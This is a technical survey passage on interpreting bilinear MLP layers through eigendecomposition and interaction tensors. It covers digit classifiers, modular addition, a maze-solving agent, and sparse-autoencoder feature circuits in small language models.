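Pearce and colleagues found that the resulting directions in a handwritten digit classifier were no easier to interpret than the ten classes. They expect the technique to become more useful, and to require more computation, as the number of outputs grows.

### Output directions that overlap

Researchers often want to describe the whole layer using a list of output directions u₁, …, u_m, such as SAE features, and their interaction matrices Q₁, …, Q_m. If the directions are orthonormal and span the output space, B is the sum of uₖ ⊗ Qₖ. If they overlap, this sum counts the shared part more than once.

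Take u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and let the layer's output be (1, 0). Its readings along the two directions are 1 and 0.6. Adding up the directions in those amounts gives (1.36, 0.48), which is too large and points the wrong way. The correct reconstruction replaces u₁ and u₂ with (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). Each of these has a dot product of 1 with its own direction and 0 with the other, and together they restore the output:

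1·(1, −0.75) + 0.6·(0, 1.25) = (1, 0)

The replacement vectors are the rows of the pseudoinverse U⁺ of the matrix U whose columns are the output directions. The pseudoinverse extends the ordinary inverse to matrices that aren't square. As long as the directions span the output space,

B = Σₖ uₖ⁺ ⊗ Qₖ

Substituting the eigendecomposition of each Qₖ then expresses the whole layer in terms of eigenvectors. The eigenvectors for one output direction are orthogonal to each other, but they can overlap with the eigenvectors for another. When Pearce and colleagues built masks to fool an image classifier, they used a second pseudoinverse, taken over the eigenvectors, so that each mask would activate only one eigenvector.

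Each uₖ has a dot product of 1 with its own replacement and 0 with every other only if the directions are linearly independent. They cannot be independent when there are more of them than output dimensions, although both of their papers state that these dot products still hold in that case. For three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, the dot products are ⅔ and −⅓. The formula for B still holds and returns every Qₖ, but the matrices are no longer independent. In this example Q₁ + Q₂ + Q₃ = 0, so editing one of them means changing at least one other. SAE dictionaries usually contain more features than dimensions, so the directions are normally linearly dependent in a language model.

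### Features that are not orthogonal

The spectral theorem makes eigenvectors orthogonal whether or not the model's features are. Let a and b be unit-length feature directions 60 degrees apart, and suppose the output is (a·x)² + (b·x)². The eigenvectors point along a + b and a − b, with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5, so neither feature is an eigenvector. If the angle were about 26 degrees, the eigenvalues would be 1.9 and 0.1, and the layer would seem to detect a single feature.

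In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that orthogonality could split a feature among several eigenvectors, and that some eigenvectors may make sense only together with others that tend to be active at the same time. In the later paper, they expect the problem to matter most when many eigenvalues are large.

Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, treat orthogonality as an advantage. They study a matrix Q that learns to match a target Q* under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. The target is a sum of orthogonal components with strengths sᵢ, and the learned strength cᵢ of each component changes at the rate

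dcᵢ/dt = −(aᵢ² + bᵢ²)(cᵢ − sᵢ)

where aᵢ and bᵢ measure how strongly the two weight factors already extend along that component. No other component appears in the equation, so Nema and colleagues argue that one can remove a component by setting its target strength to zero without disturbing the rest.

The derivation assumes that the loss is the squared Frobenius distance between Q and Q*, and that small initial weights align the learned components with the target's. Its result also applies only to the orthogonal components, not to the features. In the 60-degree example, the output is 1.25 when the input is either a or b. Removing the larger component reduces both values to 0.125, so this edit can't remove one feature without affecting the other.

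### Eigenvectors with more than one meaning

Interpretability researchers call a direction monosemantic if it responds to a single concept. Eigenvectors are not guaranteed to be monosemantic. Squaring makes an eigenvector respond equally to x and −x, which is enough to allow two meanings. In the model trained on simple stories, the top positive eigenvector for "swim" responded both to phrases that a verb can follow, such as "love to", and to text about putting on clothes, where "swim" might begin "swimsuit".

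Training may even favour such mixtures when features rarely occur together. If x₁ and x₂ are never active on the same input, (x₁ + x₂)² and x₁² + x₂² agree on all the data. The first needs only one hidden unit and one eigenvector to cover both features, while the second needs two of each. Similarly, if every digit occupied only one quadrant of its image, Pearce and colleagues would expect eigenvectors to contain an unrelated pattern in each quadrant. They expect the same problem in language models because their inputs are sparse.

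Eigenvectors also may not separate independent mechanisms of equal strength. The function x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ contains two separate ANDs and has eigenvalues ½, ½, −½ and −½. The eigenvectors for ½ could be (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2, which separate the ANDs. But (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 and (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 are equally valid, and each mixes all four inputs.

### Directions along which inputs rarely vary

An eigenvalue measures how strongly the layer responds to a direction, but not how large the inputs are along it. For example, the output 10x₁² + x₂² has eigenvalues 10 and 1. If x₁ and x₂ average zero and have variances of 0.01 and 4, respectively, the direction with the smaller eigenvalue contributes more to the output on average (4 versus 0.1).

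| Direction | Eigenvalue | Mean square of the input | Mean contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Truncating to the largest eigenvalue would keep x₁ and discard nearly all of the typical output. Sorting eigenvectors by mean activation, as Pearce and colleagues did for some images in the workshop paper, would put x₂ first. But sorting only changes the order of the eigenvectors, so it can't correct them when inputs are correlated.

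A fuller correction uses the matrix C of average products, whose entry in row i and column j is the mean of xᵢxⱼ. It is the covariance matrix when the inputs average zero. We write x = C^½z, where C^½ is the symmetric square root of C. The rescaled input z then has a mean square of 1 in every direction, and its components are uncorrelated. The output becomes

xᵀQx = zᵀ(C^½QC^½)z

Each eigenvalue μ of C^½QC^½ is the mean contribution of its eigenvector r to the output. In the example, the new eigenvalues are 0.1 and 4. If C is invertible, we can return to the original coordinates by replacing r with C^(−½)r. The resulting directions need not be orthogonal, but their readings are uncorrelated on the data. The correction can therefore recover the non-orthogonal features a and b if a·x and b·x are uncorrelated and have different mean squares.

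This correction requires data, which the method was meant to avoid. Estimating C is much simpler than training an SAE, but the correction shrinks the contribution of rare inputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues note that any measure of similarity between weights depends on a choice of which directions count, and they weight all input directions equally so that their measure includes behaviour outside the ordinary data.

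Pearce and colleagues found that image classifiers trained without added noise kept large weights on pixels near the edge of the image, and they could make a model misclassify digits by changing only pixels active in less than 1% of samples. Those weights have little effect on average accuracy but matter a great deal for security. Sorting by the original eigenvalues is therefore better for finding unusual vulnerabilities, while sorting by the corrected eigenvalues is better for explaining ordinary behaviour. In 2025, Dooms and colleagues listed the use of input statistics in their decomposition as ongoing work.

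### Sparse decompositions and other replies

If the input features are known, we can read their interactions from Q without eigenvectors. When the input is a sum of feature directions fᵢ with strengths zᵢ, the output is the sum of zᵢzⱼ(fᵢᵀQfⱼ) over all pairs (i, j). The features usually come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and need not be orthogonal.

To find features in the weights themselves, Pearce and colleagues propose sparse dictionary learning on B. Such a method could write every interaction matrix as a weighted sum of squares drawn from one shared dictionary:

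Qₖ = Σⱼ cₖⱼ dⱼdⱼᵀ

Each output would use only a few directions dⱼ, and these would not have to be orthogonal.

A single Q does not contain enough information to identify non-orthogonal feature directions. For example, squaring three features 120 degrees apart in a plane and adding them with equal weight gives 1.5(x₁² + x₂²), and rotating all three by any angle gives the same function. Several outputs together may contain more information. If one output is (a·x)² + (b·x)² and another is (a·x)² − (b·x)², their sum is 2(a·x)², whose only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is a. The flattening procedure would miss a, because it also imposes orthogonality and would return the two original outputs.

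*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* comes closest to this proposal in practice, but its autoencoders learn from a language model's activations instead of decomposing the B of a trained layer. Each latent, the counterpart of an SAE feature, is a sparse mixture of squares from a shared dictionary, with at most 0.1% of the mixing weights nonzero. Five dimensions captured most of the latents well, but without the sparsity constraint the latents were consistently high-rank.

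Relaxing orthogonality also made the individual parts less reproducible than eigenvectors, which are unique up to sign when the eigenvalues differ. Autoencoders that differed only in the strength of a sparsity penalty agreed on 15–50% of their latents, although the subspaces they captured agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar.

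## Mechanisms read from image classifiers and small tasks

Pearce and colleagues tested the eigendecomposition on small image classifiers, where each eigenvector can be drawn as a picture. They used MNIST, which has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which has images of ten kinds of clothing.

### What the eigenvectors look like

The network has an embedding matrix E, one bilinear layer without biases and a classifier head that produces ten scores. Each class's row of the head is an output direction with its own interaction matrix. Each eigenvector v of this matrix lies in the embedding space, but v·(Ex) equals (Eᵀv)·x, so one can draw Eᵀv as an image of the pixel weights. Eigenvectors for the same class are perpendicular in the embedding space, but their images need not be, because multiplying by Eᵀ can change angles.

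For most digits, the leading positive eigenvector resembles either the whole digit or one of its characteristic strokes. For the digit 5, the top two positive eigenvectors respond to the top horizontal stroke in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. Negative eigenvectors are harder to interpret, but many respond to a stroke that would turn the digit into another one. For example, the strongest negative eigenvector for 4 highlights a pattern that would probably turn a 4 into a 9. On Fashion-MNIST, the leading eigenvectors respond to edges, such as the gap between the legs of a pair of trousers.

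Looking at one eigenvector at a time can be misleading. In Pearce and colleagues' workshop paper, the three images that most activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The strongest negative eigenvector for 1 responds to horizontal lines across the middle of the image, so it probably cancels this mistake. In the ICLR paper, the positive eigenvectors for a badly drawn 5 raised the scores for 5, 6 and 8 about equally, and the network classified it as 5 because the negative eigenvectors lowered the score for 5 the least.

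The workshop paper also decomposes a network with two bilinear layers, using each eigenvector of the second layer as an output direction for the first. The second layer typically had one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue per digit. The eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue depended on sharp strokes specific to the digit, while the one with the negative eigenvalue also responded to vague shapes that resembled the digit. Pearce and colleagues suggest that this helps the network reject lookalikes, because a shape that roughly resembles a 6 lowers the score for 6, but a real 6 also contains the sharp strokes that raise it.

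### Agreement between runs and truncation

Pearce and colleagues tested whether the eigenvectors depend on the random starting weights, because we could learn little about the task from eigenvectors that did. They trained each size of network five times and compared the eigenvectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The top eigenvectors of different runs had similarities between 0.8 and 0.9, and similarity was generally higher for wider networks. In the workshop paper, the best matches between a network of width 30 and one of width 300 reached only 0.5 to 0.6, although the eigenvectors still looked alike as images. All the runs used the same training images, so some of the similarity could come from peculiarities of the dataset.

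The model needs few eigenvectors to classify the digits. In the workshop paper, keeping ten of the 300 eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by less than 1%. The ICLR paper reports that keeping "only a handful" reduced accuracy by 0.01%, which would be one image in MNIST's 10,000-image test set.

### Regularisation and overfitting

The large edge weights of classifiers trained without noise are a sign of overfitting. Pixels there are nearly always black, so a few unusual training images can determine their weights. Pearce and colleagues tried several common changes to training and looked at how the eigenvectors changed:

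| Change to training | Effect on the eigenvectors |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise on the input | Cleaner and more like digits, without the large edge weights |
| Random black or white pixels | Less interpretable than with Gaussian noise, and lower accuracy |
| Smooth patches of noise | Edge weights remain |
| Weight decay | Little change in the eigenvectors, but many small eigenvalues shrink towards zero |
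| Dropout, even above 50% | Little change, and overfitting remains |
| Shifting images by up to 7 pixels | Smoother, with the same stroke in several eigenvectors at different positions |

Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero during training, which lowers the rank for reasons explained in a later section. Dropout switches off random units during training. Pearce and colleagues suspect that dropout would matter more in larger networks.

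In the workshop paper, adding noise to the input of every layer raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Weight decay made the images cleaner but reduced accuracy. Training with both was as accurate as training without regularisation. Many different weights can therefore give the same accuracy, and regularisation can favour the ones that are easier to read.

The ICLR paper contradicts itself on how input noise affects rank. The main text says that more noise gives a lower-rank spectrum and refers to Appendix E for support. However, the appendix reports that noise increases the number of important eigenvectors while weight decay reduces it. It estimates this number with the formula

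(Σ|λᵢ|)² / Σλᵢ²

which gives 2 for two equal eigenvalues and about 1.07 for eigenvalues of 3 and 0.1. The appendix is more credible on this point because it contains the measurements. It also finds that noise concentrates each eigenvector on fewer pixels, so noise seems to produce more eigenvectors that are each more specialised.

### Adversarial masks

To test whether the eigenvectors affect classification as expected, Pearce and colleagues built adversarial masks, which are fixed patterns that push the network towards a chosen digit when added to an image. They calculated the masks from the weights, without any training or running the network.

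A mask that adds a to v·x, where v is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, changes that eigenvector's contribution from λ(v·x)² to λ(v·x + a)². If v·x is 1, a mask with a = 2 makes the contribution nine times as large. If v·x is −1, a mask with a = 1 reduces the contribution to zero, so a weak mask can have the opposite of the intended effect. Pearce and colleagues use a pseudoinverse to target one eigenvector at a time, and the resulting mask for a 3 does not look like a 3.

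The baseline used the same masks with their pixels randomly rearranged, which keeps the values but destroys the pattern. The original masks reduced accuracy significantly more than the rearranged ones and caused more images to be mistaken for the intended digit. They did so even though the network had trained on noisy images, but that training also taught it to tolerate noise like the rearranged masks, so the baseline is easy to beat. The experiment supports a causal role for the eigenvectors, but it doesn't compare their masks with those from standard attacks.

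### Casper's hidden rule

Casper's puzzle about similarity to an image of a 1 has a known answer, so the eigenvectors can be compared with it. He trained a small convolutional network on secret binary labels, and researchers had to recover the labelling rule from the network. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* gives the rule: images at a small or large L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences between pixels) from the target image are labelled 1, and the others 0. Pearce and colleagues describe the rule slightly differently, as high cosine similarity to the target or to its negative.

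Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the original challenge in *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges EIS VII*. They concluded that, of the 200 neurons in the layer they studied, 48 detected the target, 31 detected its negative and 121 did nothing. They then replaced the neurons' activations with activations from other images that were equivalent under their explanation. 93–94% of the network's labels stayed the same, which is strong evidence for the explanation.

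Pearce and colleagues' method does not work on that architecture, so they trained their own bilinear network with biases. They decomposed the interaction matrix for the difference between the two classes and found one large positive eigenvalue. The positive region of its eigenvector matched the target, and the negative region matched the negative of the target. This eigenvector was enough to perform the task. Two smaller eigenvectors sharpened the decision boundary on the training images and disappeared with more regularisation.

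A short calculation shows why one eigenvector can be enough. If the target t contains only pixels of 0 and 1, and the image x has pixels between 0 and 1, then

Σ|xᵢ − tᵢ| = Σtᵢ − 2x·(t − ½)

The distance therefore depends on a single reading, r = x·(t − ½). An image has the label 1 when r is far enough from some middle value c in either direction, meaning (r − c)² > τ for some threshold τ. The left side expands to r², a linear term and a constant, so biases can provide the threshold and the middle value. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found the same reading by trial and error, and the middle value in their solution was far from zero.

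This makes the task unusually well suited to a bilinear layer. Casper wanted researchers to explain a network they had not chosen to suit their methods, and training a new network removes that difficulty. Pearce and colleagues also had a published solution to compare with. Their experiment shows that the decomposition can recover a simple quadratic rule learned by a bilinear network, but it does not solve Casper's challenge. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) proposes a way to apply polynomial methods to ordinary MLPs without first choosing a bilinear architecture.

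### Modular addition in closed form

For some arithmetic tasks, one can write down suitable weights without training. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) studied addition modulo p, where the answer is the remainder after dividing n + m by p. His network squares each hidden unit, so its hidden layer is a bilinear layer with W = V. The input is two one-hot vectors, one for n and one for m, and there is one output for each possible answer q.

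Gromov gives each hidden unit weights that follow a cosine wave of some frequency k. With A = 2πkn/p + α and B = 2πkm/p + β, where α and β are phases, the unit computes

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½cos 2A + ½cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

The term cos(A + B) depends on the sum n + m, although each weight depends on only one of the two numbers. The unit's weight to the output for q is cos C, where C = 2πkq/p + γ. Multiplying cos(A + B) by cos C produces the term ½cos(A + B − C). If we choose γ = α + β, the phases cancel and this becomes

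½cos(2πk(n + m − q)/p)

For the correct answer, n + m − q is a multiple of p, so this term is ½ at every frequency. For a wrong answer, the cosines sum to zero over a full set of frequencies. For example, with p = 5, n = 3 and m = 4, the correct answer is 2, and the cosines for the wrong answer 3 are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, which sum to zero. All the other terms keep random phases and largely cancel when there are many hidden units.

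A bilinear layer can avoid this approximation, because W and V can read different numbers. Writing a = 2πkn/p and b = 2πkm/p, we can use the identities

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

These require four hidden units per frequency. For p = 97, there are 48 nonconstant frequencies, so 192 hidden units are enough. With suitable output weights, the score is exactly 48 for the correct answer and −½ for every other answer.

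Gromov also trained networks on about half of all pairs of numbers. The networks reached perfect accuracy on these pairs long before they improved on the rest, a delay called grokking. The trained weights were periodic, and their phases approximately satisfied γ = α + β. The trained networks needed fewer hidden units than the formula to reach perfect accuracy, because training can adjust the phases to cancel unwanted terms better than random phases do.

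The formula extends to any function of n plus any function of m. Gromov had no formula for multiplication, even though networks learned it. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) later provided one and also covered sums of many numbers. Gromov's network seems unable to learn some rules. For n³ + nm² + m, its accuracy on new pairs never exceeded 1%, about the rate of guessing for p = 97. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) is motivated mainly by training a squared network on modular addition.

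Nema and colleagues used modular addition to compare bilinear and gated networks with ones that apply a nonlinear function to each neuron. For each answer, they made a table of the network's score for every pair of inputs and measured how the table's Fourier power was distributed. In a correct addition table, the power is spread evenly over 97 frequencies, which gives an entropy of log 97, or about 4.6. An even spread over all 97² pairs of frequencies would give 9.1. They report that only the bilinear and gated networks, which use multiplication, recovered the true structure of their tasks. But they deliberately chose tasks governed by products and don't claim that bilinear layers are better in general. Their method works on any architecture in this setting, because one can run the network on all 9,409 input pairs.

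### Bilinear convolutions in a maze-solving agent

*Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg, 2024) extended the eigendecomposition to convolution layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. A bilinear convolution applies two filters to the same patch of the image and multiplies the results. Flattening the patch into a vector gives an ordinary interaction matrix, whose eigenvectors are also filters. For example, a 3 × 3 patch with 16 channels gives a 144 × 144 matrix.

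Oozeer and colleagues trained agents on four simple video games by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions. The bilinear agent matched a similar one with ReLUs and sometimes did better. In one game, the agent controls a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, to detect from the agent's activations whether cheese was at one position. They then used the probe's strongest channel direction as an output direction for an earlier layer. The top positive eigenvector responded to many patterns but most strongly to the cheese, and the top negative one reduced the response to the other patterns.

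They also removed eigenvectors to see whether the agent could still solve mazes. Keeping two per channel in the convolution layers was guaranteed to restore full performance, because each channel is a single product of two filters and its symmetric matrix therefore has at most two nonzero eigenvalues. The result from the last fully connected layer is more informative because many eigenvalues there were large, yet keeping one eigenvector per action preserved a success rate of nearly 100%.

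These tests did not remove the cheese eigenvectors, so they don't establish that the agent uses them to find cheese. Oozeer and colleagues also found it hard to interpret the eigenvectors without data, and the images that activated them most were often uninformative. The digit classifiers were easier to read partly because their eigenvectors correspond directly to pictures of the input.

### Limits of easy tasks

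MNIST is so easy that results on it reveal little about how much an architecture reduces performance. In *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, Abohwo and Mosen (2025) trained small two-layer networks with different gates, including a new one called SQS. The table gives their final test results, averaged over five runs.

| Gate | MNIST accuracy | MNIST loss | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST loss |
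|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (bilinear) | 97.80% | 0.14 | 84.61% | 0.57 |
| ReLU | 97.70% | 0.13 | 84.22% | 0.53 |
| Swish | 97.80% | 0.07 | 86.77% | 0.36 |
| GELU | 97.89% | 0.07 | 86.81% | 0.36 |
| SQS | 97.85% | 0.08 | 86.16% | 0.39 |

On MNIST, the best and worst accuracies differ by 0.19 percentage points. On Fashion-MNIST, the bilinear network is about two percentage points less accurate than the Swish and GELU versions.

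Abohwo and Mosen also repeated the eigenvector analysis using SQS as the gate, a function that passes small values almost unchanged and levels off for large ones. The most important eigenvectors had a similarity of at least 0.95 to those of a bilinear network. But a layer with this gate is not quadratic, so the eigenvectors only approximate what it computes. Eigenvectors that look right on MNIST are therefore weak evidence that a decomposition is exact.

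The digits in MNIST are also centred and similar in size, so a fixed template can match many of them. When Pearce and colleagues shifted the training images, the same stroke appeared in several eigenvectors and the rank increased. Some of the low rank they found must therefore come from the dataset's alignment. Dooms and colleagues later moved to SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs.

Small tasks with a neat rule may also mislead us about what networks usually learn. Casper's second challenge used a one-layer transformer trained to sort pairs of numbers into two classes by a complicated rule. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the network worked but argued that recovering the rule from it was infeasible. In Casper's account, the network seemed to label each pair by interpolating from nearby examples. A bilinear network that solved a task this way would still have eigenvectors,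 but they would describe the interpolation rather than the rule behind the labels.

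## Interactions between sparse autoencoder features in language models

One can draw the eigenvectors of a digit classifier as images, but an eigenvector inside a language model is a list of several hundred numbers. Pearce and colleagues therefore described a bilinear layer's inputs and outputs using features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They calculated from the layer's weights how strongly each pair of input features affects each output feature.

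### Rewriting the tensor in terms of features

The method needs two SAEs, one for the vectors that enter the layer and one for the vectors that leave it. The input SAE approximates x as a sum of decoder directions dᵢ, with strengths zᵢ:

x ≈ Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ

The output SAE has an encoder direction eₘ for each output feature m. The dot product of eₘ with the layer's output is the feature's reading, and the SAE sets all but the largest readings to zero. We can therefore treat eₘ as an output direction and contract B with it, which gives an interaction matrix Qₘ. Substituting the sum for x in xᵀQₘx then gives

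reading of m ≈ Σᵢⱼ Tₘᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ, where Tₘᵢⱼ = dᵢᵀQₘdⱼ

The array T is the bilinear tensor in new coordinates. Two different features i and j contribute 2Tₘᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ to the reading, because the pair appears twice in the sum. A feature's interaction with itself contributes Tₘᵢᵢzᵢ². If the input SAE's decoder has a bias, we can treat it as an extra feature that always has strength 1.

The formula uses a decoder on the input side, because a decoder direction is what a feature adds to a vector, and an encoder on the output side, because an encoder direction measures how strongly the feature is present. The ICLR paper's definition of T puts the output feature's index first, but its formula for the activations puts it last.

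### The size of the table

The vectors in Pearce and colleagues' small story model have 512 entries. Each SAE has four times as many features, and about 30 of them are active at a time.

| Quantity | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of input features, including self-pairs | 2,048 × 2,049 / 2 | 2,098,176 |
| Entries for all output features | 2,048 × 2,098,176 | 4,297,064,448 |
| Pairs active on one token | 30 × 31 / 2 | 465 |
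| Free entries in one interaction matrix | 512 × 513 / 2 | 131,328 |

We can search the table without building all of it. For one output feature, two matrix multiplications give a 2,048 × 2,048 slice, whose entries we can sort by size. We can also compute the leading eigenvectors of Qₘ and look for the input features most similar to them.

Each slice has about 16 times as many entries as Qₘ has free coefficients, so the entries can't be independent. Suppose a layer computes (d₁·x)(d₂·x), where d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular, so that T₁₂ is ½. If a third feature has a dot product of 0.5 with d₁ and 0 with d₂, then T₃₂ is ¼. The third feature affects the output when it occurs with feature 2, but only because it overlaps with feature 1. A long list of moderate interactions may therefore come from a single product.

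Sorting interactions by weight, like sorting by eigenvalue, ignores the data, so a pair of features that never occur together can still rank highly. Pearce and colleagues suggest studying the statistics of interactions between active features, which requires running the model on data.

In a one-layer model, token embeddings can serve as input features and unembeddings as output directions, so this kind of search does not need SAEs. In a workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues looked for skip-trigrams, where an earlier token and the current token together predict the next one. They passed the earlier token through an attention head's weights and looked up its interaction with the current token. For predicting quotation marks, 99 of the 100 largest weights in one head paired a verb such as "say" or "whisper" with a comma or colon. But when they looked up each token's interaction with itself,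 some strange predictions had high weights, possibly because of noise or the low rank of the matrices.

### The sentiment-negation circuit

Pearce and colleagues' detailed SAE example comes from the same story model, which has 33 million parameters. They say they cherry-picked it, so it doesn't show how often the method finds something so clear.

The circuit computes two features in layer 4 that are active on negations such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". One raises the scores of positive words, including "good", "safe" and "nice", and the other raises the scores of negative words, including "bad", "hurt" and "sad". Pearce and colleagues call them the not-good and not-bad features, after the phrases they help to produce. For instance, in a story about a dangerous cave, "safe" is more likely after "The cave is not" than after "The cave is", and the not-good feature would help to predict it.

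The two features' decoder directions have a cosine similarity of −0.975, so they are almost opposite ends of a single axis. The SAE needs a feature for each end because feature strengths can't be negative.

The strongest interactions for the not-good feature resemble a logical AND. Input features that predict negative words interact strongly with features for negation, but neither kind interacts much with itself. These strong interactions are much larger than 0.004, the standard deviation of interactions between different features. One input feature predicts positive words, and its interactions have the opposite sign.

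The ICLR paper first describes the features plotted as blue squares as predicting negative words, but in the next paragraph it calls them positive. The first description fits the rest of the account, in which the circuit turns a prediction of negative words into one of positive words.

Two eigenvalues of the not-good feature's interaction matrix stand out, 0.62 and −0.66, which is close to the equal and opposite pair for an AND of two perpendicular features. If we call the corresponding eigenvectors v₊ and v₋, their combined contribution is a single product:

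0.62(v₊·x)² − 0.66(v₋·x)² = 1.28(a·x)(b·x)

Here a and b are directions of length 1, about 92 degrees apart. Eigenvalues alone can't identify an AND. The evidence that the circuit multiplies sentiment by negation is that the sentiment and negation features form separate clusters when the input features are compared with the two eigenvectors. Pearce and colleagues also checked directions that don't depend on an SAE. The difference between the unembeddings of "bad" and "good" coincides with one cluster, and the layer's input for a text containing only "not" coincides with another.

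The two eigenvectors' combined activation has a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, and 0.76 when the feature is active. At 0.76, a straight-line fit would explain about 58% of the variance, so the other 510 eigenvectors still matter. Pearce and colleagues' evidence concerns how the feature is computed. They don't report removing the circuit to see whether the model's predictions after negations change, so their evidence doesn't show how much the model relies on the feature.

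### Approximating other features with a few eigenvectors

Pearce and colleagues then tested how well a few eigenvectors approximate SAE features in general. They used a layer about two thirds of the way through each of three bilinear transformers:

| Model | Training text | Layers | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ts-tiny | Simple stories | 6 | 33 million |
| fw-small | Web pages | 12 | 162 million |
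| fw-medium | Web pages | 16 | 335 million |

With one eigenvector, the average correlation with a feature's activation was about 0.65, and it rose steadily with more eigenvectors. With two, 69% of features had a correlation above 0.75, according to the preprint. Correlations varied considerably between features, ranging from 0.46 to 0.96 in a random sample of nine from the largest model.

These figures include only inputs on which the feature is active. If 30 of 2,048 features are active at a time, the average feature is active on about 1.5% of tokens. The encoder still computes a value for it on the other tokens, but the SAE discards that value. These small values would dominate a correlation over all inputs, and Pearce and colleagues found that such correlations were generally lower.

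Restricting the test to tokens where a feature is active makes sense for studying what determines the feature's strength, but it can't detect false alarms. The approximation could match the feature perfectly on the 1.5% of tokens where it is active and also be large on many others, and the correlation would still be 1. To show that two eigenvectors explain when a feature becomes active, one would also have to check whether the approximation is ever large when the feature is off.

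### The effect of SAE training time

How low-rank a feature appears also depends on how long the SAE was trained. Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on the output of layer 12 of the largest model, each for twice as long as the one before. They approximated the features with two eigenvectors each, excluding those active fewer than ten times in 100,000 activations.

| Relative training time | Normalised squared error | Loss recovered | Mean correlation |
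|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the layer's real output, with 1 meaning that predictions are no worse. Longer training barely improved reconstruction but more than tripled the mean correlation. With short training, the features fell into two groups, one with high correlations and one with low. Longer training moved features out of the low group. A feature's correlation was only weakly related to how often it was active.

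Pearce and colleagues interpret this as a hidden transition near the end of SAE training. One possible explanation is that the encoder directions of an undertrained SAE still mix several features, which would combine unrelated products in one interaction matrix. The layer's weights were the same in all five cases, so low rank depends partly on the directions chosen to describe the layer. The correlation was still rising at the last doubling, so longer training might make the features appear even simpler.

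This result affects comparisons of architectures or layers by the rank of their SAE features, because a difference in rank could come from one SAE being closer to convergence. The usual measures of SAE quality would hardly show this.

### What "from the weights alone" covers

In the abstract of the ICLR paper, Pearce and colleagues say they identified small language model circuits "directly from the weights alone". The interaction strengths do come from the weights alone, but the feature directions come from SAEs trained on about 150 million tokens of activations. Their earlier workshop paper listed independence from data and the absence of unexplained errors as advantages of eigenvectors over SAEs. Using SAEs to choose and name the directions brings both problems back, and the ICLR paper lists the dependence on data among its limitations.

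The table also leaves out whatever the input SAE fails to reconstruct. If x̂ is the reconstruction and r = x − x̂ is the error, the exact reading is

xᵀQₘx = x̂ᵀQₘx̂ + 2x̂ᵀQₘr + rᵀQₘr

T covers only the first term. The middle term can be substantial even when the squared error looks small. For example, a squared error of 15% of the activation's squared length corresponds to an error vector about 39% as long as the activation. The output SAE also fails to capture part of the layer's output. In the training-time experiment, the best SAE recovered only 66% of the loss, so a complete account of its features would still leave out much of what the layer contributes.

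The eigendecomposition avoids the input error because it applies to the real x. For a given eₘ, the eigendecomposition's sum of squares is exact for every input, including inputs unlike the SAE's training data. An input SAE helps researchers interpret the eigenvectors but doesn't affect it.

### Gradients and fitted links

In models with ordinary MLPs, researchers often use gradients to trace connections between SAE features. A common measure multiplies an input feature's strength by the rate at which the output feature changes with it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that this rate depends on the input, so the result describes one input, not the layer in general. In their example, a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one input, but we can't tell from this whether English surnames would also activate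 the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do.

The gradient also depends on the input in a bilinear layer, but T gives a formula for it, 2Σⱼ Tₘᵢⱼzⱼ for the derivative with respect to zᵢ. Suppose the output is either z₁z₂ or z₁ + z₂, and both features have strength 1. Multiplying strength by gradient assigns a value of 1 to each feature in both cases, so the result at this input doesn't show whether the output needs both features or whether each contributes separately. The table for z₁z₂ shows that it needs both, because the only nonzero entries are those for the pair.

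*Finding Sparse Linear Connections between Features in LLMs* takes another approach to ordinary MLPs, using data to fit each output feature as a weighted sum of a few input features. One output feature has weights of 0.26, 0.23 and 0.10 on three input features, the first of which responds to the word "former". The post classes this as an OR because any of the three can raise the output. A weighted sum can't represent an AND like the one in the negation circuit.

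Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train the input and output SAEs together and penalise large connections between them. They measure these connections with the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output feature changes with each input feature. With about 32,000 features on each side, the full Jacobians for a batch of 1,000 tokens would have about a trillion entries. Only active features matter, so with 32 active on each side, the calculation shrinks to 1,024 entries per token. Training a pair took about twice as long as training one ordinary SAE.

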